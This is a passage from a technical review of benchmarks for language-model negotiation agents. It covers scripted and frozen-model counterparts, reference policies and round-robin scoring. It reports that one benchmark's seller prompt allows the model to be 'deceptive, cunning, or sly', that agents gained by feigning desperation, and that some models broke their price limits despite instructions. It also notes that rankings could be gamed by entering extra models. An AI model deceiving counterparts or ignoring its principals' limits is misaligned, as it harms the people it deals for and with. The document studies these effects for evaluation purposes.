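| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.237 | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.597 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.236 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.242 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.251 | 0 |
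| Bot conceding 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 | none | 0 |
| Bot conceding 10% | 0.290 | 94.5% | 0.307 | none | 0 |
| Bot conceding 1% | 0.273 | 92.2% | 0.296 | none | 0 |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, these were leading models in spring 2026. The table's results are weak evidence of how later models would perform.

Agreement rates differ little among the models above GPT-4o-mini, but they explain why GLM-5.1 isn't first. GLM gets the best prices but closes only 90% of feasible deals when selling, compared with 100% when buying. Twelve of the 13 models captured a larger share of the zone per deal as sellers than as buyers, with the largest difference, 0.136, for Claude Opus 4.7. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether this is because the models have learned that sellers ask high or because the limits on prices favour sellers.

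All three bots beat GPT-4o-mini, but they are weak baselines for any other model. The 1% bot made nearly all its deals by accepting the counterpart's price, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 named the final price in about four deals out of five. Naming the price earns more because this counterpart often accepts a price that leaves it no profit. A slightly better bot could open 400 dollars below its own limit and raise its bid by 50 dollars a round. The published formulas imply that it would take roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the zone from the neutral bicycle seller, depending on where the seller's limit falls between two bids. The best models averaged about the same, although the bot's designer would have the advantage of knowing the rules.

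The false agreement rate is zero for every agent except Qwen, which made one bad deal. This doesn't show that the agents recognize hopeless negotiations, because the counterpart never accepts a loss, so any agent that respects its own limit can't make a false agreement. How often the agent itself walks away is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 6% of negotiations where no deal was possible, and nearly always kept bargaining until the counterpart left. GPT-4o-mini walked away from all of them, but also from nearly half the negotiations where a deal was possible. The main score doesn't reward leaving early, because a failed negotiation scores zero whoever ends it.

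Critical violations look rare because the table averages over all negotiations. In the published breakdown for ten models, every violation came from a no-deal negotiation in which the agent offered or accepted a price that would lose it money. Qwen did this in 37 of its 600 no-deal negotiations, or 6%. Only one became a deal, because the agent's price usually still fell short of the counterpart's limit. A company would want to know about the other 36, because a real seller might have agreed.

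### What the agents believe

An agent that knew nothing could give each stance a probability of one third. Its stance error would always be ½(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or 0.333. The ten models with published figures scored between 0.324 and 0.364, and only Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 were below 0.333, by less than their margins of error. Yet all ten named the right stance more than a third of the time, so they must have been overconfident, putting so much probability on their wrong guesses that the right ones didn't make up for it.

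Agents that report more accurate beliefs don't consistently earn more. Grok had the lowest belief error but came ninth in surplus efficiency, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and came fifth. The agents may not use what they know when they bargain. However, they report their beliefs in an optional field that has no effect on the negotiation, so an agent may bargain on a better estimate than the one it writes down, or fill in the field and then ignore it.

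Zhang and colleagues also found that the leading models' belief error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, and they conclude that the models don't learn during a negotiation. That may be true, but easy negotiations end early, so the averages for late rounds come from a harder set of negotiations. Comparing round two with round six in the same negotiations would be a better test.

### Computing the best possible play

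TERMS-Bench mainly compares agents with a reference policy, also called the oracle, which plays as well as possible against the known counterpart. This policy is computed in three steps.

It starts by reducing the infinitely many possible counterparts to about 300 types, each with a starting probability. Each type combines one of five urgency values from 0.1 to 0.9, one of three stances, and a limit chosen from a set of evenly spaced prices.

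After every reply, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type = old probability × chance that this type would reply this way / the same product summed over all types

The counterpart's formulas give the chance of each reply. If the counterpart walks away, for example, the program can rule out every type that could have accepted the last offer.

The program then works backwards from the last round. There, an offer is worth the chance of acceptance times the gain. In earlier rounds, a refusal leads to a position whose value the program has already worked out:

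value of an offer = chance of acceptance × gain + chance of a counter-offer × value of the next round

The program compares the value of continuing to negotiate with the value of accepting the current price and the value of walking away, which is zero. It picks the option with the highest value.

In a small example with two seller types, the seller's limit is either 400 or 500, with equal probability, and the buyer's limit is 600. The buyer has two bids left. Each can be 400 or 500, and the second can't be lower than the first. This simplified seller makes no offers and never leaves. It accepts a bid at its limit 60% of the time and a bid 100 above its limit 70% of the time.

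For the last bid, let *b* be the probability that the limit is 400. On average, bidding 400 earns 0.6 × 200 × *b*, or 120*b*, and bidding 500 earns 60 + 10*b*. Bidding 400 is better only if *b* is above about 55%.

Now go back one bid, when *b* is 50%. If the buyer bids 400, the seller accepts 30% of the time. A refusal makes the lower limit less likely, and Bayes' rule gives:

*b* = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

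The buyer should then bid 500, which is worth 63 dollars. Opening with 400 therefore earns an average of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 63, or about 104 dollars. Opening with 500 earns only 87.50, so the best plan is to bid 400 and then 500.

### Splitting the gap

Once they have the reference policy, Zhang and colleagues try to explain why an agent falls short of it. They run the agent under three conditions. In the base condition it has to work out the counterpart's type for itself. In the next, it receives a summary of the exact Bayesian probabilities each round, including the expected limit, a 90% range for it and the odds of each stance. In the last, it is told the true type. The differences in average earnings have names:

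inference = earnings with exact probabilities − base earnings

uncertainty = earnings with the type revealed − earnings with exact probabilities

control = reference earnings − earnings with the type revealed

The three parts add up to the whole gap between the agent and the reference policy. Inference should show what the agent loses by forming poor beliefs, uncertainty what it loses because even good beliefs leave doubt, and control what it loses by playing badly when it knows everything. The table below gives each part's share of the gap for four models. Zhang and colleagues state most of these shares, and the rest can be worked out because each row adds up to 100%.

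| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The diagnosis of GPT-4o-mini is convincing, and the experiment that gave agents progressively more information about the counterpart supports it without relying on the reference policy. When GPT-4o-mini was given the counterpart's full type, it repeated the details almost perfectly, with a belief error of about 0.006, but earned no more than before. GPT-5 captured nearly the whole zone with the same information.

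The figures for the stronger models are harder to interpret. A control share of −31% means that Claude Opus 4.7, when told the type, earned more than the supposedly optimal reference player. Zhang and colleagues attribute negative values to the coarse grid on which they computed the reference policy. But as their appendix describes it, the reference player isn't told the type and has only the exact probabilities. The last comparison is therefore between an agent that knows the limit and a player that has to guess it.

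The two-bid example shows how this distorts the split. A cautious buyer that doesn't know the seller's limit bids 500 twice and earns 87.50, both in the base condition and when given exact probabilities. When told the limit, it bids exactly that amount twice and earns 126 on average. The reference player earns 104, which is 16.50 more than the buyer earns in the base condition. Inference accounts for none of this gap, uncertainty for 233% and control for −133%. These figures contain no grid error, and even a perfect agent would have negative control. An agent with a control share near zero, like Grok, can therefore still be making real mistakes.

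A fairer comparison would use two reference players, one given the exact probabilities and one given the counterpart's type. The evaluator could then compare each agent with a player that has the same information.

Zhang and colleagues' claim about GPT-5 has the same problem. About 80% of GPT-5's total improvement in that experiment came from learning the limit, and they attribute this share to the difficulty of acting strategically under uncertainty. But some of it must come from the value of knowing the limit, which no skill can replace. In the two-bid example, even a perfect player earns 22 dollars less without knowing it.

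### How far to trust the yardstick

The best models earned about 77% of what the reference policy earned. This figure probably understates their ability, because the reference policy has information that no agent gets. It is given the counterpart's family, as well as the tone and posture behind each message, which agents have to infer from the text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the advantage in reading messages and describe the resulting gap as an upper bound.

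The grid has the opposite effect, making the reference policy weaker than a true optimum. Zhang and colleagues give the spacing between possible limits as 50, but prices in the main test span only 100 units, which would allow only two or three limits. Their total of about 300 types implies about 20 limits, so the spacing may belong to a version with prices up to 1,000. Even 20 limits would be five units apart, which is a fifth of an average zone.

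The published averages suggest that the reference policy captures about 90% of the zone. One table lists it as having full information, but a fully informed player can do better than 90%, since GPT-5 captured nearly 97% when it knew the limit. A score of 90% would be plausible for a player that has to guess the limit, or for an informed one on a coarse grid. Publishing the policy's decisions in a few negotiations would show which it is.

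A finer grid wouldn't make the reference policy more general. Zhang and colleagues state that the policy is optimal for their simulator and isn't a claim about ideal human negotiation. It does well partly because it exploits this counterpart's tendency to give up its entire profit about half the time. An agent that moved closer to the policy by learning to ask for the counterpart's entire profit might do worse with real suppliers.

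### Knowing the other side's priorities

Cosentino and colleagues studied how agents act on what they know in a different way. Their agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time, warranty and colour. Each side had private weights on these terms, and its score ran from 0, equivalent to walking away, to 1, its ideal contract. Some agents also received a list that ranked the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving the list to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both.

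The two sides' scores added up to 1.096 when neither had information about the other's priorities and 1.148 when both did, so the information helped a little overall. But when only the seller had it, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller identified the buyer's priorities and tended to concede them without getting enough in return. Requiring agents to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the final contracts more efficient.

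The researchers took the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on agents filling in a form for the evaluator. However, the experiments used Qwen3-235B and were replicated on DeepSeek-R1, both of which are older than most of the models in TERMS-Bench. The counterpart was also a language model, so an informed seller's loss may partly reflect how the buyer responded.

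GPT-5's large gain from learning the limit shows that some kinds of information can help a model a great deal. A buyer who knows the seller's limit knows almost exactly what to bid. A list of priorities is harder to use, because the agent has to find something it can give up with little loss, offer it at the right moment and insist on something valuable in return.

### Real prices, same counterpart

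Across eleven models, the rank correlation between the main test and the version with Amazon prices was 0.90. It falls only to 0.87 without GPT-4o-mini, which came last in both. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, with a score of 0.710. Most of the stronger models scored about the same or slightly higher with Amazon prices, while Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini each lost about 0.10, nearly as much as Qwen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real prices magnify differences in ability because strong agents make better use of the product's public reference price.

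Because of how the limits are set, an agent can tell whether a deal is possible by comparing its own limit with the reference price. When a deal is possible, the seller's limit is the reference price minus a random margin, and the buyer's limit is the reference price plus another. When no deal is possible, the seller's limit is above the reference price and the buyer's is below it. Suppose the agent is buying headphones with a reference price of 80 dollars. If its limit is 90, a deal is possible, and the seller can accept 80. If its limit is 70, no deal is possible, and the agent can know this before the seller says anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that product details made hopeless negotiations easier to recognise, but an agent could recognise every one of them from its own limit and the reference price.

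The variant changes the prices but keeps the counterpart's rules, under which the chance of acceptance depends on how good an offer is as a fraction of the public price range. In round five of ten in the main test, a neutral, moderately urgent seller accepts its own limit 48% of the time and the buyer's limit about 80% of the time. With Amazon prices, the zone between those limits is so narrow compared with the range that the same seller accepts 48% of the time at one end and 50% at the other, so its profit barely affects whether it accepts. The high correlation is therefore evidence that the ranking holds when the prices change, but not that it would hold with a different seller.

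### From shares to dollars

Surplus efficiency gives a narrow zone as much weight as a wide one, but a company cares more about the deals with more money at stake. In the commercial extension of TERMS-Bench, the agent buys *n* units to resell, and its profit is:

profit = *n* · (resale value − price − fulfilment cost) − fixed overhead

The main score is the regret rate, the share of the best achievable profit that the agent fails to earn. In 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592, for a regret rate of 29%, and the best bot made $48,776, for a rate of 50%. GPT-4o-mini's regret rate was 80%. It walked away from 66% of the scenarios, and a third of the deals it closed lost money. Its average profit margin on completed deals was roughly 26%, about the same as the other weak agents', because that average leaves out the profitable deals it missed.

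A longer version chains these purchases together. The agent starts with some cash, pays operating costs for each period and each round of bargaining, and goes bankrupt if the balance falls below zero. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, never went bankrupt and finished with 380 to 443 dollars on average. Grok finished with 110 dollars and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, which is too little evidence to call it a riskier buyer. GPT-4o-mini finished with about 21 dollars and went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

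Zhang and colleagues report that the strongest model ended with about 21 times as much cash as the weakest, and they compare this with a 14-fold spread in surplus efficiency. Their main results show only a 3.7-fold spread in efficiency, from 0.189 to 0.694. The ratio of final balances also depends heavily on the operating costs they chose. Slightly higher costs would push GPT-4o-mini's balance towards zero and make the ratio far larger, even if every agent bargained as before.

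## Using one frozen language model as the counterpart

The scripts described so far can respond only to moves their designers anticipated. If the bicycle buyer offers 450 dollars now and 30 more next month, or asks for a free lock in place of a discount, a price formula can't respond. A language model can deal with both, so many testers use one as the counterpart. They keep the comparison fair by using the same model, version and prompt against every agent. In TERMS-Bench, a language model only puts into words the decisions the simulator has already made, but a frozen-model counterpart also chooses its own prices and decides when to accept.

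### AgoraBench

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgoraBench, which tests buyers in nine kinds of market. In some, the seller stocks several cameras and the buyer can settle for a cheaper one. In others, the buyer can pay in instalments, the seller has a monopoly, or the seller has had a recent scandal. Both sides may lie in all but the simplest market. A scripted seller would need separate rules for each of these markets.

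In the main comparison, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sells to five OpenAI and Google models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 sells to six newer models. The seller's prompt lists its products with their costs and selling prices. The prompt tells the seller to get the highest price it can in a limited number of turns, to hide its costs and to quit if it can't sell above cost. It also allows the seller to be "deceptive, cunning, or sly". Each reply contains a private thought, a message and an action, such as an offer or an acceptance. The buyer always starts with the same greeting, and the seller's first price is always above the buyer's limit, so the buyer has to bargain.

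Oh and colleagues hold the model, prompt and products constant, but the replies still vary because both sides run at temperature 1. They therefore average the results of ten conversations per product in each market.

Two conversations in the paper show how unpredictable the seller can be. In both, it first notes privately that it will accept any price above 400 dollars for a camera. In one, it accepts 450 because that is "still a profit". In the other, it rejects 450 as below its cost and later sells for 480.

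A tester could estimate this seller's behaviour by putting the same bid to it many times. For one bid after one history, measuring the chance of acceptance to within five percentage points takes about 400 replies. Ten possible bids in each of five rounds make 100,000 sequences, so the tester would need about 40 million replies, even if the buyer's wording never changed. Computing the best possible play, as the TERMS-Bench reference policy does approximately, is therefore impractical.

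AgoraBench's score, called MERIT, adds three parts:

MERIT = 1.01 · surplus + 0.88 · price reduction + 1.10 · match

Surplus is the buyer's share of the zone of possible agreement. The price reduction is the difference between the seller's first price and the final price, divided by the difference between the first price and the seller's cost. The match measures how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 when they are the same. A failed negotiation scores 0, and the maximum score is 3. Oh and colleagues fitted the weights to a survey in which people chose the better of two negotiations from the buyer's point of view.

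Suppose the bicycle seller opens at 700. A buyer who pays 450 has a surplus of 0.75, a price reduction of 0.83 and a match of 1, for a score of 2.60. A buyer who pays 600, its limit, has no surplus but still scores 1.40. MERIT therefore rewards closing a deal much more than surplus efficiency does. When GPT-5.1 bargained freely with the DeepSeek seller, it made an average profit of $22.50 per attempt. When a fixed formula set its bids, the average rose to $25.10, but its MERIT score fell from 1.85 to 1.42 because it closed only half of the sales. A company that resells cameras would prefer the higher profit, though someone who needs a camera might agree with MERIT's ranking.

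### ChatGPT as the fixed opponent

The bidding formula came from an earlier benchmark, where it exposed a serious weakness in the frozen counterpart. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 930 Amazon products. One version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, played the seller against every buyer and the buyer against every seller. Xia and colleagues chose ChatGPT partly because it rarely agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides. They set the seller's cost at the lowest price in each product's history, the list price at the highest, and the buyer's budget at 80% of the list price. A deal was possible for about 95% of the products.

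They added up each buyer's surplus efficiency over all its sales. Every buyer had a negative total, because the models often paid more than their budgets. GPT-4 did best, at −34. Xia and colleagues then let a formula choose the bids and left only the wording to the model:

bid at turn *t* = (0.5 + 0.5 · *t*/*T*) · budget

With this formula, Phi-2, a small model with no chat training, scored 2,016. The opening bid is around 40% of the list price and the seller's cost averages 51%, so a careful seller would usually refuse it, but ChatGPT often sold at a loss. It made a deal in 88% of the sales where no price suited both sides, even though the formula never bids above the buyer's budget. The published figures imply that ChatGPT's total against Phi-2 was about −1,300.

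A buyer can capture at most the whole zone from a seller that respects its limit, but Phi-2 averaged about 2.6 times the zone per deal. So the benchmark was mostly measuring how far a buyer could push ChatGPT below its cost, and opening with a low bid and raising it regularly doesn't require a capable language model.

The same formula did badly in AgoraBench. With one product on offer, it closed 43% of sales with the Gemini seller and 36% with DeepSeek. Oh and colleagues explain that Gemini keeps haggling until the talks reach an impasse, while DeepSeek leaves early. The scenarios also differ. The formula takes 60% of the available turns to reach the seller's cost in AgoraBench's camera sale, where the cost is 400 and the budget is 500, but only 28% for an average product in the Amazon benchmark.

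The DeepSeek results also suggest that wording matters. The formula closed 5% of sales when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worded the bids and 77% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Since the bids followed the same schedule, either DeepSeek responded to the wording or some models failed to relay the offers properly. If DeepSeek responded to the wording, a frozen model can test how well an agent words its messages, which a seller that ignores arguments can't.

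### Same buyers, different frozen sellers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of simulated procurement, gives a better idea of how much the choice of seller matters. Its agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. Every model playing a given role gets the same prompt, which includes the payoff formulas and the rate at which a deal loses value for each side as talks continue.

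The study mostly pairs models with copies of themselves, but it also has the best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba trade with one another. Arranged by seller, the results amount to three tests with a frozen counterpart. The figures are the buyer's share of the surplus, from 240 negotiations each (two of the nine follow from other figures in the study):

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
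| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

The buyers' shares depend heavily on the seller. For example, GPT-5.2 gets more from the Qwen seller than Gemini gets from the GPT seller. But the buyers rank in the same order against all three sellers, with Qwen first, Gemini second and GPT last. The closest result, Qwen's lead over Gemini when GPT sells, is only about two standard errors.

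The study describes Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairings. As a buyer, it averaged 66.7% against other companies' models, compared with about 60% for Qwen. But Gemini's average includes tests against the generous Qwen seller, while Qwen's does not, because Qwen faced that seller only when tested against itself. When both buyers face the same seller, Qwen does better than Gemini.

Changing the counterpart affects the size of the gap between two models more than its direction. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 beats the smaller GPT-5-mini by 2.7 percentage points when the seller is GPT-5.2, but by 10.4 points when the seller is GPT-5-mini. A tester who used only GPT-5.2 as the seller might conclude that the smaller model is nearly as good.

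The study compares its agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given the other's and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The equilibrium describes how two ideally rational players would bargain, but it isn't a best reply to GPT-5.2 or any other real model. When delay costs the buyer much more than the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the language-model buyers averaged 40%, so an agent that accepted its equilibrium share would do far worse than average. When delay costs the seller more, the equilibrium gives the buyer 91%, but the models got 71%. The models' tendency to split the surplus evenly may also make a frozen model a poor test of strong bargainers, because it raises the shares of weak buyers and limits those of strong ones.

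### Versions that disappear or change

A benchmark can use a company's model only while the company keeps it available. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the ChatGPT version that Xia and colleagues used. According to a user replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* on the company's forum, the GPT-4 version they tested was shut down earlier, on 26 March. OpenAI will also shut down two of the nine models in the procurement study, GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o-mini on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give only two weeks for previews.

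After the language model playing the seller is shut down, new agents can't negotiate with it, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The benchmark's maintainers can test several agents against both the old seller and its replacement while both are available. They have to do this early because the agents can be shut down too.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "chat-latest" began to point to a newer version on 24 November 2026, and that OpenAI will keep updating it regularly. If the simulated seller runs on "chat-latest", two agents tested a week apart could face different sellers. The same problem could have affected customers who used the older ChatGPT version through Microsoft. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* announced that, from 13 November 2024, it would upgrade the model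 for anyone who had chosen automatic updates. Using a dated version and turning off automatic updates prevents silent changes, but the provider can still shut the model down.

### Prompts, appeals and leaks

Changing the prompt can alter the counterpart as much as changing the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the buyer's share in talks between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when they were limited to numerical offers. The prompt's figures for how much each side lost from delay had the largest effects, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the surplus.

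Some instructions have little effect. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had language models negotiate the price of a house. One prompt put the buyer in a weak position, with young children, a cramped apartment and no alternative house. GPT-4o-mini still anchored at $225,000, as it did in the other scenarios. A designer who writes "you are desperate to buy" therefore needs to check that the instruction changes the model's behavior.

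Those prompts gave the buyer a private target of $225,000 and a limit of $235,000. Most models opened at the target, so a seller who noticed this could infer the target from the first bid. ChatGPT had a similar weakness in the Amazon benchmark, where its first bid as a buyer averaged 91% of its budget. If it opened at $546 for the bicycle, a seller could guess that it would pay about $600. An agent tested against such a buyer could do well by learning this ratio, which would be useless against another buyer.

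Language models can also be too agreeable. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, feigning desperation raised a model's payoff by 20% against the standard GPT-4. Agreeable counterparts also make some measures useless. In the procurement study, all 1,440 negotiations between different companies' best models ended in a deal, so the agreement rate couldn't distinguish the agents.

### Breaking the rules of the role

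The older and smaller models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* often accepted contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions not to. This happened in 36% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20% of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The three best models never did so when negotiating with copies of themselves. In most of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods.

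Language models acting as sellers also sometimes sell below cost. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B had a sell-below-cost error rate of 35.9%, almost as high as its deal rate of 36.3%. Reinforcement learning reduced the error rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 14.8% to zero.

Errors like these raise the scores of agents that happen to trigger them. If the bicycle seller accepts 350 despite its limit of 400, the buyer's surplus efficiency is 1.25. Capping the score at 1 still gives the buyer the maximum score for the seller's mistake. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) instead uses a round-robin, in which every model negotiates with every other, partly to find out which models induce their opponents to break their limits.

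### Does a model favour its own family?

Oh and colleagues found that models usually closed more deals with opponents from the same company. Both Gemini models did so in all five markets compared, and GPT-4o did in four of the five, but GPT-4o-mini was an exception. This could give Gemini buyers an unfair advantage when Gemini plays the seller. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest MERIT score of the five models that faced the Gemini seller, but it may have been the best buyer anyway. None of these five models also faced the DeepSeek seller, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

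A higher deal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a better price. In the procurement study, GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini by 16 points when GPT-5.2 was also the seller, but by only 11 to 13 points with the other two sellers, so it apparently gained nothing from facing its own model. Qwen had its largest lead over Gemini when Qwen was the seller, so there may be no general rule. Detecting favouritism requires a separate test that uses people as the reference.

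### Evidence from simulated customers

The most careful study of the effects of swapping the simulated person is *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which concerns customer service. It uses the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a customer, played by a language model, change or return an order. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes in the shop's database and gives the customer all the requested information.

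Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 tasks and changed only the customer's model:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate, with standard deviation over three runs |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The same agent thus gained almost nine percentage points when the customer changed. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at explaining what the customer wants, or it may have seen the tasks during training, but Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell which.

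The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, so the agent's average success rate with GPT-4o was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the gap was larger on some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on the tasks where it always failed with GPT-4o, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o.

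Part of the first difference probably comes from how the tasks were selected. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were likely only hard. A fresh set of simulated runs would have made a fairer comparison. Across all six difficulty levels, the average gap between simulated and American customers was 15.1 points.

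The simulation represented some people much worse than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was also lower for the second group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6% for the first. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, respectively. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

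Simulated customers were polite in 39% of their turns, about twice as often as people, and also asked questions about twice as often. Their conversations failed for different reasons, too. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated customers and 24% with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A developer working from the simulated conversations would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

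Seshadri and colleagues also added an instruction to the GPT-4o customer's prompt to use polite phrases sparingly. Eleven of the 18 tasks then moved to a different level of difficulty, but with five runs per task, chance alone would move seven or eight even if the first results were exactly right. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three runs out of 90. The instruction brought the simulation closer to some groups of people and further from others.

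All of these tests used one agent, so they show that the simulated customer affects an agent's score, but not that it affects how several agents rank. The procurement results suggest that a ranking can stay the same even when scores change a lot. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several models as customers and, where possible, checking the results against a diverse group of people.

### Making a frozen model more reliable

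A tester can avoid shutdowns by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that define it, and recording the exact files, software, settings and prompt. The code from Xia and colleagues can run both sides locally. A model with 34 billion parameters took about an hour on one high-end processor to cover all 930 products. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3.2, AgoraBench's second seller, although Oh and colleagues used it over the internet. But models small enough to run cheaply may be the ones that fail to keep to their limits.

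Program code can enforce those limits. In the freight market, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues applied the same checks to language models as to every other negotiator, rejecting illegal offers and any that retreated from an earlier position. For the bicycle, the program would block any acceptance below 400 and request another reply from the seller. It has to hide the blocked message from the buyer, because a buyer that saw "Deal!" followed by a refusal would learn that its bid was just under the limit. These checks prevent losses, but a seller that gives in too easily will still sell at 401.

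Using several counterpart models shows whether a result depends on a particular one. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* ran its whole protocol on two models for this reason. The tester should choose the models before seeing any results and report the results for each model separately.

Published transcripts let others check what the counterpart did and what the two sides agreed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and extracted the final quantity and payment. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated this for 300 negotiations. The two models agreed in every case on whether there was a deal, but in one contract they disagreed about whether the payment was per unit or in total. The researchers then searched all the conversations and corrected the four such contracts they found. A scripted counterpart that reads prices from a separate field wouldn't have this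 problem, but it couldn't discuss the instalments or the free lock.

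## Letting agents negotiate with one another

Testers can also have the agents they are evaluating negotiate with one another, rather than with a separate script or frozen model. This method is called cross-play. In a full round-robin, each agent meets every other as both buyer and seller, so all agents face the same opponents, except that none faces itself.

### Separating the agent from its partner

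A round-robin provides enough data to estimate how much of a score comes from the agent and how much from its partner:

buyer's score = overall average + buyer effect + seller effect + pairing effect + luck

The buyer effect is how much more an agent earns than other buyers, whoever is selling. The seller effect is how much more buyers earn when a particular agent sells than when other agents do. The pairing effect is anything specific to that buyer and seller, such as a buyer whose style gets a worse response from one seller than from others. Psychologists call this breakdown the social relations model and use it to study groups in which everyone deals with everyone else.

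The procurement study from the previous section provides a real three-agent example. Across its nine combinations of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 60.7%. The model averages give these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Share when buying | Buyer effect | Share when selling | Seller effect | Average of both roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
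| GPT-5.2 | 49.1% | −11.6 | 49.6% | −10.3 | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.4% | +1.7 | 47.3% | −8.0 | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.6% | +9.9 | 21.1% | +18.2 | 45.8% |

For GPT-5.2 buying from Gemini, the overall average and the two effects predict a share of 60.7 − 11.6 − 8.0, or 41.1%. The actual share was 43.0%, and the 1.9-point difference is due to pairing and luck. This difference is no more than 2.6 points for any of the nine combinations. The seller accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between combinations, the buyer for almost a third, and pairing and luck for only 1%.

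Qwen is the best buyer and by far the worst seller, so testing it in only one role would be very misleading. Gemini ranks first and Qwen last when results are averaged over both roles.

Most tournaments leave out self-play, which distorts simple averages. That is how Gemini came out ahead of Qwen as a buyer in the previous section's mixed pairings. With *n* agents, the correction is:

buyer effect = [(*n* − 1)² · *B* + (*n* − 1) · *S* − *n*(*n* − 1) · *M*] / [*n*(*n* − 2)]

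Here *B* is the agent's average as a buyer, *S* is what the others average when buying from it, and *M* is the overall average. For Qwen, this gives (4 × 60.15 + 2 × 72.7 − 6 × 60.5) / 3, or +7.7 points. Gemini gets +2.6, so the correction puts Qwen back ahead of Gemini without using self-play. The correction matters less in a larger field, where each agent misses only one opponent out of many.

### How one entrant can change the ranking

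If there are pairing effects, adding an agent can reverse the order of the existing agents. Otherwise, the new agent would raise or lower all their averages by the same amount, so their order would change only by chance.

The hard bargainer from the earlier example earns 70 against conciliatory counterparts and 20 against aggressive ones, while the soft bargainer earns 50 and 45. Suppose they face nine opponents besides each other, five conciliatory and four aggressive. Both average 47.8 against these nine. Adding another aggressive agent puts the soft bargainer ahead by 47.5 to 45, while adding a conciliatory one instead puts the hard bargainer ahead by 50 to 48. A developer could therefore improve its best model's ranking by also entering several weaker models that the best one handles particularly well.

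The organiser can check for this problem by removing each entrant in turn and recalculating the ranking. This requires no new negotiations.

### PieArena

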